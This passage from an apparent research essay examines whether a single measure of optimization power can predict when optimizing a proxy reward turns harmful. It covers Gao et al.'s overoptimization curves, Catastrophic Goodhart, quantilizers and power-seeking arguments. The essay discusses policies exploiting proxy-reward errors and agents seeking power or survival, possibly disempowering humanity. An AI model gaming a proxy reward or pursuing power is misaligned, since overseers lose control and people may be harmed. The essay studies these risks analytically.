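| 50 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

Optimizing the wrong goal does harm from the start in the first case, but in the second it helps at first and does harm later. The theorem applies only to the limit that both columns approach.

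The theorem also proves only that a catastrophic goal exists, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. If training mistakenly assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to one random state at the junction, the agent prefers the crash only 2.5% of the time, because the error has to affect the crash state and the value has to exceed 0.9. Cross and colleagues suggest that training might favour simple goals, but the probability of a goal would then depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. However, Cross and colleagues' definition excludes goals that are harmful under only some optimizers, so the theorem leaves out some dangerous goals.

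Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and maximizes an imperfect proxy for the designer's true reward. They use bits to measure how much information the proxy contains about the true reward, rather than the agent's optimization power. A proxy built from a 1,000-bit message can contain at most 1,000 bits about the true reward. They argue that avoiding catastrophe with a fixed proxy would take an impractically large amount of this information.

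In the setting Marklund and colleagues study, an AI can cause a catastrophe only if it is competent. An untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over, while a superintelligent one pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world. The researchers conclude that limiting capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. Applying this conclusion requires a way to tell how much optimization is too much.

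### Looking for the turning point

KL divergence from the original model is the usual candidate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested it on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then optimize the language model to score highly on it. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao et al. used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and measured how the gold score changed as they optimized for the proxy score.

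They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gold scores fitted

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Both curves rise and then fall, but they have different shapes. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 in both formulas, the first peaks at 4 nats and the second at about 400. (The real coefficients differed between the methods.)

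KL divergence worked well as a measure of optimization within one method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. But reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so they judged KL divergence inadequate for comparing amounts of optimization between methods.

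KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect the reward. If a model starts ending every response with the same one of 1,024 equally likely phrases, its divergence from the original model is 10 bits, even if nobody cares about the phrase. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only 8.5 bits. Yudkowsky's measure differs from KL divergence even for best-of-n, since it gives the best of 1,000 responses an average of 10.8 bits when responses are ranked by the proxy.

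The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, but that wasn't a common scale either. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score than the other method to reach the same gold score, and later peaked at a higher gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the KL divergence formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But even within reinforcement learning, KL divergence may not be enough to predict overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for divergence didn't change the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization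 at the same divergence.

The number of samples doesn't fully describe best-of-n either. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a version that doesn't always choose the candidate with the highest proxy score. When the proxy is wrong, how strictly this version should favor high scores depends on n.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a common scale. It found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence budget or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. The formula closely fitted results based on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model, both for best-of-n and for tilting, which makes responses with higher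 proxy scores exponentially more likely.

Tilting has the same form as the Boltzmann optimizer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in this way and finds that it can amplify errors in the learned reward. It is encouraging that one formula works for both best-of-n and tilting, but both methods favour high-scoring responses from a fixed model, so they are a weaker test than Gao and colleagues' comparison.

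### When a small divergence hides a large risk

KL divergence can still limit how much a policy changes the average reward. In Aouad and colleagues' model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a policy limited to K nats of KL divergence can't raise the average by more than σ√(2K). The same bound applies to decreases, so a policy limited to 2 nats can't lower the average by more than two standard deviations.

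This guarantee fails when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than on a bell curve. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that some policies can then get arbitrarily high proxy rewards without being any more useful than the original model, even with a penalty on KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can instead lead to arbitrarily high true utility. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

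Suppose a useless response has a one-in-a-trillion chance, and the proxy mistakenly scores it at a million. Raising its chance to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average proxy score but takes only 0.02 nats of divergence. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.2. This is more worrying if the rare response is a disaster, because 0.02 nats is then enough to make the disaster a billion times more likely.

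A stricter cap avoids this. Cross and colleagues recommend considering quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of actions instead of taking the best one. If that fraction is measured by probability under a trusted baseline, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. With q = 1/1,024, a disaster that had a one-in-a-trillion chance under the baseline has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance under the quantilizer, however wrong the goal is.

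The unit of this cap is meaningful because each additional bit doubles the maximum factor by which risk can increase. But the cap keeps risk low only if the baseline is safe. It also applies to each choice separately, so over 100 successive choices, a 10-bit cap allows some sequences to become 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as under the baseline.

### Services, power and partial orderings

Eric Drexler questioned the assumption that all this optimization would belong to one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, and that AI research could become automated without any single system rewriting itself. Adding up their scores wouldn't measure how strongly one agent pursues one goal. A translation service and a chip-design service could both score highly without either trying to control anything.

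One reply is that people may choose to build agents anyway. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) notes that language models aren't very agentic by themselves, but people can already embed them in systems that plan and carry out tasks. Such systems could be very valuable economically. Drexler's alternative therefore does more to weaken the claim that dangerous agents are inevitable than the claim that they are possible.

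Arguments about power-seeking concern what agents would do, and they usually start from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as resources and survival, help with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues' POWER, which averages the best attainable result over many reward functions, comes from work on this idea. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims that people often combine: power may help agents achieve many goals, agents may pursue it, and they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

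He argues that existing theorems don't establish the third claim. Many assume very little about what designers will do, model highly capable agents with simple forms of reinforcement learning, or leave out moral understanding and motivation. Some of the threats they describe may also have easy technical fixes.

Tarsney defends part of the first two claims without relying on a particular model of the environment. His agents maximize expected utility, and he represents ignorance of their goals by drawing utility functions at random without favouring any outcome. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that no such goal, including power, can rank all of an agent's options. This leaves only a partial ordering, which doesn't rank Oberman's rich person who can't leave the house against the poor person who can travel.

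Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, an option that gives an agent a 99% chance of its favourite outcome is worth at least 0.99, so the agent prefers it to any alternative worth less. Tarsney's conclusion partly answers Thorstad, because it applies to the extreme degree of power that his third claim concerns. But it doesn't answer his objection that designers don't choose goals at random and may succeed in giving agents goals that count against taking such power.

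### What would justify a single number

Most of these arguments can do without a general measure of optimization power, but they need different evidence.

| Argument | What it needs | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI could quickly overtake people | An ordering and a calendar | Shrinking gaps between milestones chosen in advance, with a record of how much people contributed |
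| Bostrom's ratio predicts the speed of improvement | Units of effort and intelligence | Separate estimates of effort and recalcitrance that predict later progress |
| Unlimited optimization of a wrong goal can be catastrophic | A limit | Evidence of how often training produces such goals |
| Optimizing a proxy becomes harmful beyond some point | A scale for each method | Turning points that the scale predicts for new models |
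| Agents tend to seek power | A partial ordering of options | Agents' choices when one option offers everything another does and more |

Relying on a single number would be justified if it could predict when further optimization of a proxy starts to reduce the true reward, even for a method left out of the fit. Researchers could test this by giving best-of-n, reinforcement learning and a planning program the same proxy and the same starting behaviour, then fitting the relation between the number and the true reward using only two of them. If the fitted curve also predicted the turning point for the third, people could use the number to set limits across different kinds of systems. KL divergence failed a simpler version of this test in 2022, when the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning didn't match.
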